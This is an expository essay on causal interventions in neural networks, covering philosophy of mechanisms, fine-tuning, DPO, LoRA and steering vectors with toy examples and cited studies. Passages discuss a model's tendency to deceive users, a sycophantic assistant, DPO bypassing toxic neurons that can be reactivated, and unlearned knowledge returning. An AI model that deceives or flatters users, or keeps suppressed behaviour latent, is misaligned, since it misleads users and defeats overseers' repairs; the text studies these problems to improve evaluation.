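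Romero's version applies to each part separately. According to Krickel, it requires that every intervention on the whole also change some part, and that every intervention on a given part also change the whole. She thinks this is too strict, because the same whole can often be made up of different parts. In the earlier example of a feature that is the sum of two activations, moving them from 6 and 0 to 3 and 3 changes both activations but not the feature, even though both are parts of it.

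Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, defend a theory that answers much of this. Every member of the set must be a part of the whole, and every cause of the whole must also change at least one member. This must remain true however many further causes researchers discover. If the set would still pass without a particular member, that member must be removed. This would exclude the car's windshield, because every way of stopping the car, including the hammer, also changes one of the working parts.

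### Intervening on the input instead

Craver and colleagues responded to the impossibility argument by giving up interventions on the mechanism as a whole. They describe a mechanism as a process that starts with an input and ends with an output. For example, a tap on the head makes the roundworm *C. elegans* move backward. The tap is the input, the movement is the output, and the question is what happens in between.

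Researchers use three kinds of experiment to find out whether a particular touch neuron is involved when a worm reverses after a tap. They can disable the neuron, tap the worm and see whether it still reverses; stimulate the neuron without a tap and see whether the worm reverses; or tap the worm and record the neuron while the worm reverses. Each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim about earlier and later events, and none involves intervening on the whole to change a part. Together they are meant to show that the neuron is causally between the tap and the movement.

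Craver and colleagues add that the neuron must be doing the same thing in each experiment. A tap might make it fire in an oscillating burst, while an experimenter's electrode makes it fire steadily at 80 Hz. Both are "activation", but the effect of one isn't evidence about the effect of the other. The amount of activation also matters. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster but can't kill it, whereas extreme stimulation can.

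Baumgartner and Casini reply that this abandons most of what Craver wanted. Constitution becomes a kind of causation, because finding the parts of a mechanism now means finding what lies on the path from input to output. The experiments also can't show that something is not a part, because another part may compensate for its loss, as when a person stays healthy after losing one of two kidneys.

Baumgartner and Casini also think the notion of being "causally between" is unclear. It might mean only that there is a causal path from the tap to the neuron and another from the neuron to the movement. Two experiments would then be enough, and requiring the neuron to do the same thing in each would be pointless. Or it might mean that the tap's influence passes through the neuron on at least one occasion. The three experiments don't establish this, as Baumgartner and Casini show with an abstract counterexample.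 In a worm version of it, the neuron would respond to the tap only under one set of background conditions, and the movement would respond to the neuron only under a different set. If researchers happened to do each experiment under the conditions that suit it, all three would succeed, even though the tap's influence never passes through the neuron.

The counterexample is contrived, but a similar mistake would be easy to make with a language model. Investigators might switch off a feature on one set of prompts, strengthen it on a second and record it on a third. All three results could suggest that the feature carries the effect of the user's message to the reply, even if it doesn't do so on any prompt. Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the background stable, blocking the other paths, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. Investigators can do this with a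 model because they can run it repeatedly on the same prompt.

### Changing a state of mind

Psychologists have a related difficulty with beliefs, moods and intentions. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman, 2018) discusses the philosopher John Campbell's argument that Woodward's account needs amending before it can apply to psychology, because it requires interventions to be surgical. The switch condition, for example, would require an experimenter to take full control of a person's intention, so that it no longer depended on the person's own reasons. But psychologists want to know what intentions do when people have reasons for them.

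Eronen (2020) argues in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* that the interventions psychologists can make are usually soft and fat-handed. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether negative thoughts cause anxiety or merely occur alongside it. She needs to reduce the thoughts and see whether the anxiety decreases. But anything she does to reduce them is likely to change several other psychological variables too, which makes the intervention fat-handed, and it won't completely determine how negative the thoughts are, which makes it soft. Eronen says nobody knows how much such an intervention can show about causes.

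Psychologists also can't reliably measure what an intervention changed, so they can't tell how fat-handed it was, and they don't always try. *Making inferential leaps*, a 2022 article that cites Eronen, describes a review by Chester and Lasko, who found that for most manipulations, researchers had either done no validation or used only measures of the intended target. Those measures can't detect a change in something else.

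Eronen adds that psychologists usually find causes by comparing groups, and that a group result doesn't show what causes what in any individual. He suggests, among other things, that they pay more attention to finding robust patterns, without claiming that these are causal.

Interventions in psychology and biology can be fat-handed for different reasons. Negative thoughts and poor sleep are separate things, so a precise enough treatment might change one and not the other. No treatment can change the folding of a Mimosa's leaves separately from the processes that make it up. Researchers who study neural networks face both problems, but unlike psychologists, they can record every activation before and after an intervention.

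### A model's tendency to deceive

A model's tendency to deceive, for example, is a higher-level variable. On any particular prompt, the model's activations determine whether it is about to deceive the user, just as the processes in a leaf's cells determine whether the leaf folds. An investigator who makes the model less deceptive on that prompt must therefore change some activations. Changing the activations that make up the deception does not by itself prevent her from attributing an effect to the change in deception.

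An invented model with three activations shows where the objection does apply. The first two activations are 5 and 3, and their sum, 8, is the strength of the model's tendency to deceive. The third is 6 and controls how readily the model makes definite claims. The percentage of replies that deceive the user is the strength multiplied by the third activation, which is 8 times 6, or 48%.

| Intervention | Strength of the tendency | Third activation | Deceptive replies |
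|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 48% |
| Lower the first activation from 5 to 1 | 4 | 6 | 24% |
| Lower the third activation from 6 to 2 | 8 | 2 | 16% |
| Do both | 4 | 2 | 8% |

When the investigator lowers only the first activation, she changes two variables, the activation and the tendency. She can still attribute the whole fall in deception, from 48% to 24%, to the tendency, because the activation isn't a rival explanation. If she also lowers the third activation, deception falls to 8%. She would be wrong to attribute all 40 points to the tendency, because making the model more reluctant to commit itself would have lowered deception by 32 points without affecting the tendency.

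Baumgartner and Casini's condition against superfluous members correctly excludes the third activation from the tendency. If the first two activations stay at 5 and 3, the tendency stays at 8 whatever happens to the third. Changing the third is therefore a side effect. The investigator should test the first two together, because the tendency can still change when only one of them is fixed.

Nobody has a formula for a real model's tendency to deceive. Investigators may find a direction in the activations that is strong when the model deceives people, but they can only hypothesize that this direction makes up the tendency. The objection to Woodward's amendment matters here because all of a model's replies depend on its activations, so an investigator could describe everything her intervention changed as part of the tendency to deceive. Every intervention would then be permissible, including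 one that reduced deception by making the model refuse to answer.

It is also hard to tell whether an intervention on a network is horizontally surgical. Baumgartner and colleagues assume that researchers already know which parts of a system are genuine units, as they do with transistors. A steering vector usually changes many activations in the same layer directly. If each activation is a unit, the intervention resembles the hammer. But if the unit is a feature spread across the layer, the same vector might change only one unit, as long as it doesn't also strengthen or weaken other features.

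A feature in a model's later layers might weaken whenever the model becomes less deceptive, simply because it responds to what earlier layers have computed. That wouldn't spoil an experiment on the earlier layers, since the change in the feature is a consequence of changing the target and not a separate path to the outcome. But if an investigator mistook the later feature for the source of the deception and switched it off, the model would go on deceiving people.

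## What retraining and fine-tuning change inside a network

Developers who fine-tune a model choose example replies and a training algorithm, and the algorithm computes the changes to the weights. The developers don't choose which activations to change. The investigators who blamed the "agree with the user" feature never acted on that feature directly, so the precision of their repair depended on what the training changed.

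### One step of training

Training reduces the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the ones the developers want. When they train on example replies, the loss is low if the model gives those replies a high probability. Because the loss depends only on the outputs, two versions of the assistant that answer identically have the same loss, even if one no longer has the agreement feature and the other has kept it but acquired a fact-checking habit that overrides it.

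For every weight it is allowed to change, the algorithm computes how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient of the loss, written ∇L. In the simplest algorithm, gradient descent, each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η∇L

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A weight stays the same only if a small change to it would not affect the loss.

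Now let Z be any quantity inside the network, such as the strength of the agreement feature on a particular prompt. Z also has a gradient, ∇Z, the list of rates at which Z changes with each weight. After a small step, the change in Z is approximately the sum, over all the weights, of each rate multiplied by the change in that weight. Putting in the step above gives

change in Z ≈ −η (∇Z · ∇L)

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. To this approximation, Z stays the same only if the inner product is zero, meaning the two gradients are orthogonal. That happens if Z and the loss depend on entirely different weights, or if the positive and negative products cancel exactly.

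Two unrelated vectors with millions of entries are usually close to orthogonal, so a single training step may barely change most of what goes on in a large model. But a variable Z that influences the misbehaviour is related to the loss. If Z affects the loss, ∇L contains a multiple of ∇Z, so ∇L · ∇Z contains the same multiple of ∇Z · ∇Z, which is positive. The step therefore pushes Z in whichever direction lowers the loss, unless the rest of ∇L pushes it back. This means training is most likely to move other causes of the outcome, which are the variables that make an intervention fat-handed.

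### An example with two weights

Suppose a model's output is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are activations and w₁ and w₂ are weights. On the training prompt the activations are h = (1, 2), and the weights start at w = (1, 0), so the output is 1. The developers want it to be 0. All of the unwanted output comes through h₁, so an investigator would be right to blame that route.

The developers use half the square of the output as the loss, so the gradient is the output multiplied by h, which is (1, 2) at the start. Each step moves w₂ twice as far as w₁ because h₂ is twice as strong as h₁, even though the second route contributed nothing to the problem. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go to (0.9, −0.2) and then (0.85, −0.3), and the output falls to 0.5 and then 0.25. The output keeps halving as the weights approach (0.8, −0.4).

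At that point the output is 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0, and the training has succeeded. The first route still contributes 0.8, so it is 80% intact, and the second route now contributes −0.8, which cancels it. The formula for the change in Z gives the same split. The gradient of the first route's contribution is (1, 0), and its inner product with (1, 2) is 1. For the second route the gradient is (0, 2) and the inner product is 4, so the second route accounts for four fifths of the change in output. The training does not change 2w₁ − w₂, for example, because the gradient of that quantity, (2, −1), is orthogonal to (1, 2). Its value is 2 both before and after.

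On a different prompt, with h = (1, 0), there is no cancellation and the output is 0.8, down from 1 before the training. Anyone who tests the model only on prompts like the training prompt will miss this drop.

Setting w₁ to zero would have been a surgical repair, and it would also have brought the loss to zero. Gradient descent instead ends at (0.8, −0.4) because that is the solution nearest the starting point, about 0.45 away, whereas (0, 0) is 1 away.

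### Removing a mechanism or bypassing it

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines whether training treats real mechanisms in the same way. The researchers built known abilities into small models so that they would know what to look for after fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they trained a model to count how often a certain letter occurs in a string, and that letter was almost always a. They then fine-tuned the model to count the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could find the answer by counting a as before and adding one.

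The model did roughly that, and it failed on strings where the relation between a and b didn't hold. When the fine-tuning used a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and weakened the new ability. A probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a "wrapper" around the old capability. But when the learning rate was ten times higher and the pretrained ability was of little real use for the new task, the probe did worse, so the old computation had suffered some damage.

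They repeated the test on models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop using plot twists and then trained to use them again. Some of the models still wrote many twists after the first fine-tuning. The best comparison is therefore between the two models whose twists had fallen to 12% of stories and a control model that had never seen a story with a twist, which also started at 12%. After 30 steps of training to use twists, the two fine-tuned models used them in 44% and 56% of stories, and the control in 31%. The fine-tuned models had evidently kept something that made twists easier to relearn.

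Companies use direct preference optimization, or DPO, to train real assistants. Developers show the model pairs of replies and train it to make the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The model's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

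Lee and colleagues had already found neurons in GPT-2 that make toxic words more likely when they are active. DPO barely changed the weights of these neurons or any other weights in the model. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. But the neurons were less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations they receive. When the researchers made a few of these neurons easier to activate, the toxicity returned to about its original level, so DPO had bypassed the mechanism and left it in place.

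The bypass was spread over many layers, whereas the wrapper in Jain's models was in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the difference arises because preference training, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, includes a term that penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

They attributed the fall in toxicity to the quieter neurons, which explain only part of it. The explanation was plausible because these neurons promote toxic words and DPO did quieten them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested it on GPT-2 medium and three newer models by activation patching. They kept each original model's weights and gave only the toxic neurons their post-DPO activations. In GPT-2, DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210 on their measure, and patching the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it to 0.465, which is 24% of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B,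 the same patch produced 3% of the effect. The investigators of the flattering assistant made the same kind of mistake when they credited a 36-point fall to a feature that accounted for 5 to 9 points of it.

Yang and colleagues found the rest of the effect spread over all the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Between 52% and 58% of them had shifted away from toxicity and nearly all the others had shifted towards it, and the fall in toxicity was the difference between these opposing shifts. The researchers then patched four groups of neurons at once, all of which had shifted away from toxicity. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, about 85% as much in Llama-3.1-8B, and about 94% as much in Gemma-2-2B. Patching could reduce toxicity more than DPO partly because it left out the neurons that had shifted towards toxicity.

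Further training can also undo a bypass by accident. Suppose the developers fine-tune the two-weight model again for an unrelated purpose, on a prompt with h = (0, 1) whose output should be 0. The model outputs −0.4, so gradient descent raises w₂ to 0 and leaves w₁ at 0.8. The output on the original prompt then returns to 0.8, because w₂ no longer cancels the contribution of w₁.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes networks trained to forget one of the logical clauses they had learned. Further training on unrelated clauses brought back knowledge of the forgotten clause. During this recovery, the weights moved almost entirely along the same line as they had during the erasure, so the unrelated training had mostly reversed the erasure rather than teaching the network the clause in a new way.

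*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a score for how much a model has really forgotten. It uses three models: one that learned the facts, one trained without them, and one that learned them and was then trained to forget them. The researchers first copy activations from the model that never learned the facts into the model that knows them, layer by layer, and measure how much worse its answers become. They then do the same with activations from the model trained to forget. The score is 1 if the answers get just as bad, which means the knowledge is gone, and 0 if they stay good, which means the knowledge is still in the activations.

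### How long the old mechanism lasts

Whether training removes a mechanism also depends on how long the training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol can expand into several equivalent strings, as one idea can have several wordings. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of the wordings, half of them in the main experiment. The models soon stopped producing the omitted wordings. But when an omitted wording appeared in a text, the models still treated it as equivalent to the others and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

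The formula for the change in Z helps to explain the delay. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so its gradient is the sum of an average part, common to all batches, and a random part. Luo and colleagues propose that the average part neither damages nor protects the model's understanding of the deleted wordings, which would make this an example of the orthogonal case. The random part still moves the weights, but in varying directions, so its movements partly cancel. After t steps, a steady push has moved a weight by an amount proportional to ηt, while random pushes have typically moved it by an amount proportional to η√t. Moving a weight a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random ones.

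This implies that tripling the learning rate should make the models stop producing the deleted wordings three times sooner and stop understanding them nine times sooner. The researchers trained at three learning rates, and the results fitted both predictions. In another test, they changed the loss so that a wording stopped contributing once the model had made it sufficiently unlikely. The models' understanding of the deleted wordings decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

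They trained with Adam, a common algorithm that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Every weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. Side effects then depend on the inner product of ∇Z with Adam's step, and a weight that hardly influences the loss can move as far as one that strongly influences it.

Luo and colleagues also compared their network with a simplified version in which the output depends linearly on the changes in the weights, the approximation behind the formula for Z. The simplified version suppressed the lowest-level wordings at the same speed as the real network, but it didn't account for what happened at the higher levels. The formula is therefore a guide to the beginning of training, and nobody has a comparable one for all of training.

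A model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone behaved similarly. It stopped writing French well before the 100th step, but could still represent the meaning of French sentences until about then. If it saw French again before that point, it recovered its French immediately, but after that point it recovered much less well. An English and Turkish model gave similar results. The evidence is weaker for larger, publicly available models. In two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing programs, the researchers found the same separation between writing and representing only in some cases.

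If these results carry over to assistants, a short repair will usually leave the old mechanism working, and a long one will gradually damage both it and other mechanisms that the repair wasn't meant to change. Luo and colleagues delayed or prevented the damage by adding a penalty that pulls the weights back toward their original values.

### Effects on unrelated text

The corrected dialogues in the flattery example all concern users who are wrong. Training on such a uniform dataset seems to change how a model processes even unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), using 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to have some peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice, play a guessing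 game without revealing a secret word, or express a love of cats.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For the first five tokens of each sample, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences. The average was a vector that clearly reflected the training data. It would have been close to zero if the fine-tuning had affected only how the model handled cakes. Adding the vector to the model's activations during ordinary requests made the model write about recipes or cats.

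Minder and colleagues then gave this information to another language model and asked it to work out what each model's training had been about. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the information, but with ten times as many chances to question the models, it did so for 39%.

To find out what the vector did, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, but only along that direction. Three models that had learned false facts then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, so the shift had been helping them there. Two of them became better at predicting unrelated text. For the third, a version of Gemma, the effect on unrelated text was no different from that of replacing a random direction. The researchers conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting, because every training example concerned the same subject and the models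 could reduce their loss by leaning toward that subject all the time.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the shift, even at one ordinary sample for every ten of the others. The models also tended to learn the false facts less well, and a small Llama learned them considerably less well. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces. This doesn't show that broad training is surgical, because training on varied data could make just as many changes that differ from one text to the next, and averaging over many texts would tend to miss them. It picks out a constant shift in one direction.

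The side effects of fine-tuning can be easier to detect than its intended effect. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two automated methods for describing how a model's answers differ before and after fine-tuning. One test model was a version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, but both found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or stopped before the end. Those differences were real, and any of them could affect an outcome an investigator wants to study.

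Researchers can nevertheless sometimes find which part of a change causes the new behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, looked for directions that differ between a model and its fine-tuned version. In ten narrowly trained models, they found directions that caused the new behaviour and could use them to reduce it. Some of these models had learned false facts, and some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on bad behaviour in one area leads to bad behaviour in general.

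### Training fewer weights

If fine-tuning is fat-handed because it moves so many weights, an obvious remedy is to let it move fewer. The most popular method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, was designed to save memory, but it also limits what training can do. The developers freeze each original weight matrix W₀, which is a grid of numbers, and add the product of two narrow matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

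Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds to it the product of two smaller matrices, B and A, multiplied by a scaling factor that depends on α. Only B and A are trained. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a rank of 8 have 65,536 between them. Whatever the input, the added part can change that matrix's output only along r directions.

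The limit is less strict for the model as a whole, where the resulting changes in activations may spread over many more than r directions, according to *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026). One adapter can directly add changes in at most r directions, but most models have adapters in many layers, and the later layers transform what the earlier ones have added. A low rank doesn't prevent a bypass either. The correction in the two-weight example, (−0.2, −0.4), is a single row and therefore has rank one, so LoRA could make exactly the same correction.

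LoRA seems to disturb models less on average. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that models stay closer to their pretrained knowledge with LoRA, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) controlled for the possibility that LoRA simply trains less thoroughly by comparing models that had reached the same accuracy on six text-classification tasks. Those trained with LoRA had still forgotten less of their original ability to model language. But with some choices of α and learning rate, LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned models with nearly the same accuracy.

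Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared the weights. Any matrix can be broken down into channels, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output with a certain strength. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the strongest existing channels. LoRA usually added strong new channels unlike any in the original matrix, which they call intruder dimensions. They found these in Llama 2 at ranks up to 256, but not in a version trained on mathematics at a rank of 2,048, where LoRA hardly restricts the weight changes. When they weakened the intruder dimensions after training, the models recovered much of what they had forgotten and lost very little accuracy on the new task. Much of the forgetting could therefore be separated from the new learning, although the same training had produced both.

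Developers can also freeze whole layers and train the rest. In the two-weight example, the result depends entirely on which weight they freeze:

| Weights that training may change | Final weights | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (0.8, −0.4) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only w₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Only w₂ | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |

Training w₁ alone repairs only the faulty route, but the developers have to know beforehand that the first route is at fault. Training w₂ alone works equally well on the training prompt, although the second route did not cause the problem and the first is unchanged.

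If the developers freeze the earlier layers and train only the later ones, the earlier activations stay exactly the same on any given text, because they don't depend on any weight that changed. Suppose the agreement feature is in layer 10 and the company trains only layers 20 and above. The feature will be as strong as before on the same text, so any fall in flattery must come from a change in how later layers use the feature or from something else. Training only the early layers, however, changes activations in the frozen later ones, which take the early layers' output as input.

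Developers who want to train only the relevant layers have to find them first. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) describes a way to do this after a trial run. The researchers trained adapters on a small Qwen model with four datasets, then neutralised one component at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred next word changed. Their score ignores the direction of the change, so a component that lowered the probability of the preferred word counts as much as one that raised it by the same amount.

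A change that shows up in the late layers may also depend on changes elsewhere. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests this by running the fine-tuned late layers after the original model's early layers, then after the fine-tuned early layers, and comparing their effects. If the late layers have a larger effect after the fine-tuned early layers, the effect of training depends on changes to both. Looking at the fine-tuned model alone would show only that its late layers matter.

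### Different results from the same training

The effects of a repair also depend on the model's starting weights. Suppose that another two-weight model starts at w = (0, 0.5). On the training prompt, with h = (1, 2), its output is also 1, so it has the same fault, but the fault comes entirely from the second route. The same training moves the weights to (−0.2, 0.1), where the output on that prompt is 0. On the prompt with h = (1, 0), the output was 0 before the repair and is −0.2 afterwards, so the repair has introduced a new error.

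Networks that behave alike can differ internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained 20 pairs of networks, giving the two members of each pair different training histories and then the same further training. At the end, their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%. The members of a pair still gave different answers to 2.7% of the test cases, and their internal representations remained measurably different.

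Some of this variation comes from the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) shows that networks differing only in their seed develop markedly different representations early in pretraining and keep them. It concludes that these differences affect how well later fine-tuning generalises. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, cites work linking different ways of generalising to different internal mechanisms.

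Differences in weights can, however, exaggerate differences in what networks do. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained the same LoRA adapters from 15 random seeds for a model that predicts brain activity. The weight changes from any two seeds were almost orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.026), but the resulting changes in the predictions were highly correlated (0.934). The weights differed because each adapter's matrix A starts with random values and changes little during training. To find out whether two repairs did the same thing, an investigator should therefore compare activations, not weights.

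*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models from three seeds on the same data to see how much their biases varied. It points out that such comparisons are rare for large models because each run is expensive. A company that retrains its assistant once to fix a fault can record which activations changed, but it can't tell which of those changes another run would also have made.

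## What steering changes inside a network

Steering leaves the weights alone, and the developer can choose where to act and run the same prompt with and without the steering vector. This makes it look like a cleaner experiment than retraining, but the vector carries every consistent difference between the prompts that produced it, and developers often add it at a strength the model never reaches by itself.

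### Making a steering vector

Suppose the company in the flattery example decides to steer its assistant instead of retraining it. It collects N messages in which the user is wrong and pairs each with two replies, one that flatters the user and one that corrects the error. If a(x⁺) stands for the activations at one layer with the flattering reply, for example at its last token, and a(x⁻) for those with the correction, the steering vector is the average difference:

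v = (1/N) Σ [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* calls this method contrastive activation addition. An older method used a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and often failed in other contexts or larger models. Averaging over many pairs removes differences that vary from pair to pair, but not differences that most pairs share. If the flattering replies are also warmer and longer, v will contain warmth and length as well as agreement.

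A simple model makes this exact. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Subtracting one average from another keeps this form, so the steering vector is

v = Δf₁w₁ + Δf₂w₂ + Δf₃w₃ + …

where Δf is the difference in a feature's average strength between the two groups of replies. A feature drops out of v only if its average is the same in both.

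To reduce the flattery, the company would add the vector with a negative strength α. It would also have to choose which tokens to add it to, which in practice ranges from every token to only the last one in the prompt.

### Routes from the vector to the reply

Steering is a soft intervention that affects the reply only through the activations at the chosen layer. It is therefore surgical if the target is the whole activation vector at that layer. But the company wants to test one concept, agreement with the user, so anything else the steering vector changes at that layer is an off-target variable.

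The most obvious way steering can have unintended effects is by changing other features. Suppose the layer has only two activations, the direction for agreement is (1, 0) and the direction for warmth is (0.6, 0.8). Agreement has an average strength of 4 in flattering replies and 1 in corrections, while warmth averages 3 and 2. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups, 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.6, 0.8). If a later layer measures each feature as a weighted sum of the activations, using the feature's direction as the weights, subtracting the vector once lowers the agreement reading by 3.6 and the warmth reading by 2.8, although the two groups differed in average warmth by only 1.

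Better prompts would remove only part of the side effect. If the company matched the replies for warmth, the vector would be (3, 0), and subtracting it would still lower the warmth reading by 1.8, because the two directions overlap. Overlap is common because, as Shi and colleagues explain, a layer can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has activations, and networks seem to represent more features than that.

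A side effect on warmth could matter a great deal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which strengthening a "happy" or "loving" vector greatly increased sycophancy. If the company's vector includes some of the "happy" vector, subtracting it could reduce the flattery even if the agreement feature has no effect.

The vector can also change the reply without any later layer using the concept. The model's final step turns the activations into scores for the next word. The same survey reports that a vector added at the last layer works much like substituting words, for example by forcing a reply to begin with "Step". The company's vector might only make words like "absolutely" less likely. The company would then count fewer flattering replies, even though the model treated the user's claim as before.

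A large steering vector can also activate neurons that play no part in the behaviour being studied. Small overlaps between features may have no effect on later layers that respond only above a threshold. Suppose a neuron activates when its input exceeds 1, and its direction has an overlap of 0.1 with agreement. At a natural strength of 4, agreement contributes 0.4 and the neuron stays inactive. If steering raises agreement to 40, the contribution is 4 and the neuron activates, although it plays no part in the model's ordinary flattery. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts that are inactive on the activations a model naturally produces in a given context but influence behaviour when an intervention activates them. The paper notes that some are harmless, while others can undermine a claim about the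 model's natural mechanism.

### Effects on other behaviour

Researchers who evaluate steering distinguish between efficacy, which is whether steering changes the intended property, and specificity, which is whether it changes only that property. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) observes that many studies have measured efficacy but few have measured specificity. It suggests checking whether a steered model keeps its unrelated abilities, still refuses harmful requests, and stays safe when users try to trick it.

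*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared the effects of steering against social bias on pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate scores hid this. The researchers hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activations vary more unevenly across directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours. Deployed assistants are fine-tuned, so an investigator who steers one to check a diagnosis may be using the method where it is less precise.

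*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on average. The team made eight vectors for biases such as age, gender and race, and tuned them on the BBQ question set. Scores improved by 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test and 1% on a third, so the gains were smaller on data not used for tuning. An average improvement also doesn't show which outputs changed, which is the problem Raedler's team identified.

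Reducing one bias in a model can worsen others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten models and found that reducing one bias frequently affected untargeted biases, sometimes doing more harm than good. The methods included activation patching and a form of steering that acts on the output scores, but not steering vectors of the kind described here. *SteeringControl* (2025) is a benchmark that scores the steered behaviour separately from others that may shift with it.

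AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of steering methods, has no such separate score. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe it in *Steering LLMs?*, the researchers give a model ordinary instructions, steer it toward a concept such as baseball, and have GPT-4o rate each reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. Wu's team found that asking the model to include the concept worked much better than the other methods, and that simple baselines beat steering with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list.

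AxBench's harmonic mean of three ratings checks for some side effects, because a vector that turns replies into nonsense scores badly. However, a steered reply could mention baseball naturally and answer the question in good English, but get a fact wrong that the unsteered model gets right. None of the ratings is designed to detect this. They also do not cover whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Nor does AxBench measure the mechanism. Prompting scored best, yet a successful prompt does not identify any internal variable as a cause. A ranking of methods by how well they control a model is therefore a poor guide to which makes the best experiment.

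### Changing a state that the model uses

To judge steering as an experiment, researchers need a case in which they know what a genuine change to the model's internal state would do. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) constructed such a case by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves through eight states and write down its state after each move. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order, so the model has to update the hidden bit move by move. They used two sets of update rules, based on two mathematical groups, the quaternion group and the dihedral group.

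They then changed the hidden bit inside the model without changing the written text. They subtracted the average activations for the current state from those for the state with the opposite bit. They kept the part of this difference that lay in 16 directions associated with the hidden bit, and added it at layer 12 on the token where the model had written the bit. If the model computes from this internal value, which they call a register, it should apply the next move to the edited state. They scored only cases in which the edited and original states lead to different results.

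The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases under the quaternion rules and 91% under the dihedral rules, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit was not just pushing it toward a fixed answer. They also copied in activations from a real occurrence of the opposite state, where a different move had followed. The model applied the current move in 80% of cases under the quaternion rules and 90% under the dihedral rules, and repeated the copied continuation in the rest. Mistral-7B, from another company, gave similar results after the same training.

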